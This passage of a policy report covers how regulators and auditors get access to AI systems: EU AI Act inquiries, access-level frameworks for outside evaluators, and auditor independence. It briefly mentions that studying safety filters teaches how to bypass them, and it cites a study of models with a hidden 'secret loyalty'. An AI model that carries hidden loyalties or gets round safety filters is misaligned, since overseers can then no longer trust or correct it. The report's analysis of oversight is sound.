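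In November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open in December or January.

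A reply to such a request is still a provider's explanation. It deserves more trust than a refusal letter because the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, but the Commission has to check the answer to know whether it is misleading. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, makes a similar complaint about the AI Act as a whole. Its signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

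The AI Act may also fail to cover the models that matter most. It exempts research, and legal experts doubted in October that it applied to these incidents, which happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a dispute over the exemption could decide whether the Commission may examine it.

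In October 2026 the Commission published draft procedural rules for investigations under Article 75a. The rules govern an accused company's access to the Commission's evidence and give auditors no further access to the company's system. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the company's outside advisers would read the file on its behalf. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. For an investigation that long, investigators would need old versions of the model and its logs, which the AI Office can order a company to keep.

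### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, relies on disclosure and does not entitle auditors to see any code, weights or records. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. When they release a model, they must also describe how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but they can comply by reporting that none did.

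### What providers fear

Even where a law grants access, somebody has to arrange it without harming the provider or its customers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks from a developer's point of view. Output probabilities alone can help an outsider work out a model's size and design. An evaluator who studies the filters that block harmful requests learns how to get past them, and a leak would pass that knowledge to criminals. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

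Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think safeguards used in other industries would probably contain these risks. Each safeguard also makes the auditor's work harder.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised reading room with escorts | Documents, code and weights | Travel, fixed hours, and staff who can see what the auditor is looking at |
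| The provider's own devices and temporary accounts | Files that someone could copy | The auditor's usual tools, and certainty that the device shows the real files |
| Interface that runs the auditor's code | Weights | Time lost on correcting errors, and direct evidence of which model ran |
| Confidentiality duties | Trade secrets and security details | Freedom to publish the evidence behind a finding |
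| Tasks divided among auditors | The design as a whole | A view of how the parts work together |

The auditors could have missed the problem with the lender's formula if their tasks had been divided. Suppose one auditor reads the formula and sees a flag for risky districts, while another gets the list of districts but isn't told what the lender uses it for. Neither can tell that the flag is a proxy for ethnicity. To detect this, at least one person on the team needs to see both the formula and the list.

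Supervised rooms suit large models better than small ones, because an auditor cannot memorise billions of weights but can easily remember the three in the lender's formula. The lender therefore has to rely on the auditor's duty of confidentiality to keep the formula secret. But small models are easier to inspect fully, and few of them could help a criminal.

Privacy is a separate problem, because the records an auditor needs belong partly to the provider's customers. Under the GDPR, even regulators may process personal data only as far as necessary and proportionate. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let companies use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias when no other data will do, which makes proxies easier to investigate. But companies may not give anyone else access to the data, and they must delete it after correcting the bias.

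The lender could therefore lawfully check whether its flag is a proxy, but an outside auditor apparently could not see the same data. The lender might run the auditor's program on its own computers and share only summary figures, such as the refusal rate for each group. The auditor would then have to trust the lender to use the right records, and nobody could repeat the test once the data was deleted.

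Providers also complain about the demands on their staff, who have to prepare the access, supervise visitors and answer questions. Some companies have nobody with experience of this work. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms to shorten negotiations and a single member of staff to coordinate each evaluation. Longer evaluations help auditors but can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues count more than 20 working days as long, which gives auditors time to design their own tests and repeat any that fail. In 2025 Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

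### Three proposals for how much access to give

Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. It keeps the provider's code and data private, costs relatively little, and lets auditors use the same test on systems that work in different ways. They also argue that query results are clearly evidence about the system, whereas evidence from code or training data is less conclusive. Query results are evidence about that system only if the provider has not substituted another model. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice.

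Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test to decide how much more access it needs. The auditor starts from a presumption, as a court does, and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Suppose a lender is allowed to break a rule in fewer than 1% of cases, and an auditor finds no violations in 100 random cases. If the law presumes that the lender complies, the lender passes. If the law presumes the opposite, the lender has to show that such a clean result would be unlikely at a violation rate of 1%. The chance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the lender has not proved its case. With 300 clean cases, the chance falls to about 5%. A lender therefore has a reason to offer more access if it carries the burden of proof, and less if it doesn't.

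Charnock and colleagues focus on the most capable AI models and define three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Clear jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

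The access levels are meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not precisely define that term.

Charnock and colleagues first discuss access to the model, information about it and time separately, which is sensible because a company can be generous with one and strict with another. The three levels then combine the first two. In the study of models with a secret loyalty, auditors failed with queries but found promising leads in the training data. An auditor who wanted all the training data but needed only queries to the model would not fit any of the three levels.

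*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which classify audits by how much confidence their results deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including its security, its safety decisions and the models that only its staff use. At the highest level, they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

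The best current practice reaches only the first level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies and consider the top two unachievable with current technology and organisation. So no audit of a leading AI company can yet rule out serious deception by that company, however much access it grants. Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold and to expire when those conditions change. This would address the problem of a provider updating its model the week after the visit.

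These proposals are compatible because they address different questions. Cen and Alur set a minimum for access and a way to decide what else is necessary, Charnock and colleagues give companies and evaluators a common vocabulary, and Brundage and colleagues tell readers how far to trust the result. The last is the most useful to the refused applicant. It would help her to know whether the auditor had confirmed that the inspected formula was the one that scored her, and hearing only that the auditor had white-box access would tell her little. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

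### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

The DSA requires platforms to hire and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that reports too many problems may lose the next contract. The DSA therefore forbids fees that depend on the result and bars firms from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Ten years is still long enough for an auditor and a platform to become close, and a platform can still prefer firms known for lenient reports.

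New York City's Local Law 144 also relies on independent auditors. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have them audited for bias every year and publish a summary. Cen and Alur put the penalty at up to $1,500 per violation, which is a small amount for a large employer.

Some high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office need an outside assessment before they go on the market. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, the Commission assigns this assessment to an approved body, and the provider pays that body directly. The provider cannot replace a harsh assessor with a gentler one, so assessors have less to fear from being strict. However, the rule will cover few of the systems that judge people. Of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk in their own right, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessment, which excludes credit scoring.

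The AI Office can also recover the full cost of its investigation from the company when it finds a violation in a system it supervises. Inspectors therefore do not depend on the company's goodwill for their budget, but they must not let the prospect of recovering costs influence their findings.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They would also impose waiting periods on people who move between companies and auditors. They recommend a non-profit body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of US public companies.

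The Commission chooses the experts for evaluations under Article 92. It must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts an expert has had with the provider, or with other providers, over at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert they consider unqualified or biased, but cannot veto the choice.

These rules do not automatically exclude experts with ties to the industry. METR, for example, has an agreement with OpenAI and staff inside Anthropic's offices, and the Commission would have to weigh those ties before appointing it to evaluate either company's models. Rejecting every expert with such ties would exclude many of the people who know the systems best, but accepting them would mean using evaluators who need the company's goodwill for their next visit. The Commission can reduce that dependence by setting the questions itself and ordering the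 access.
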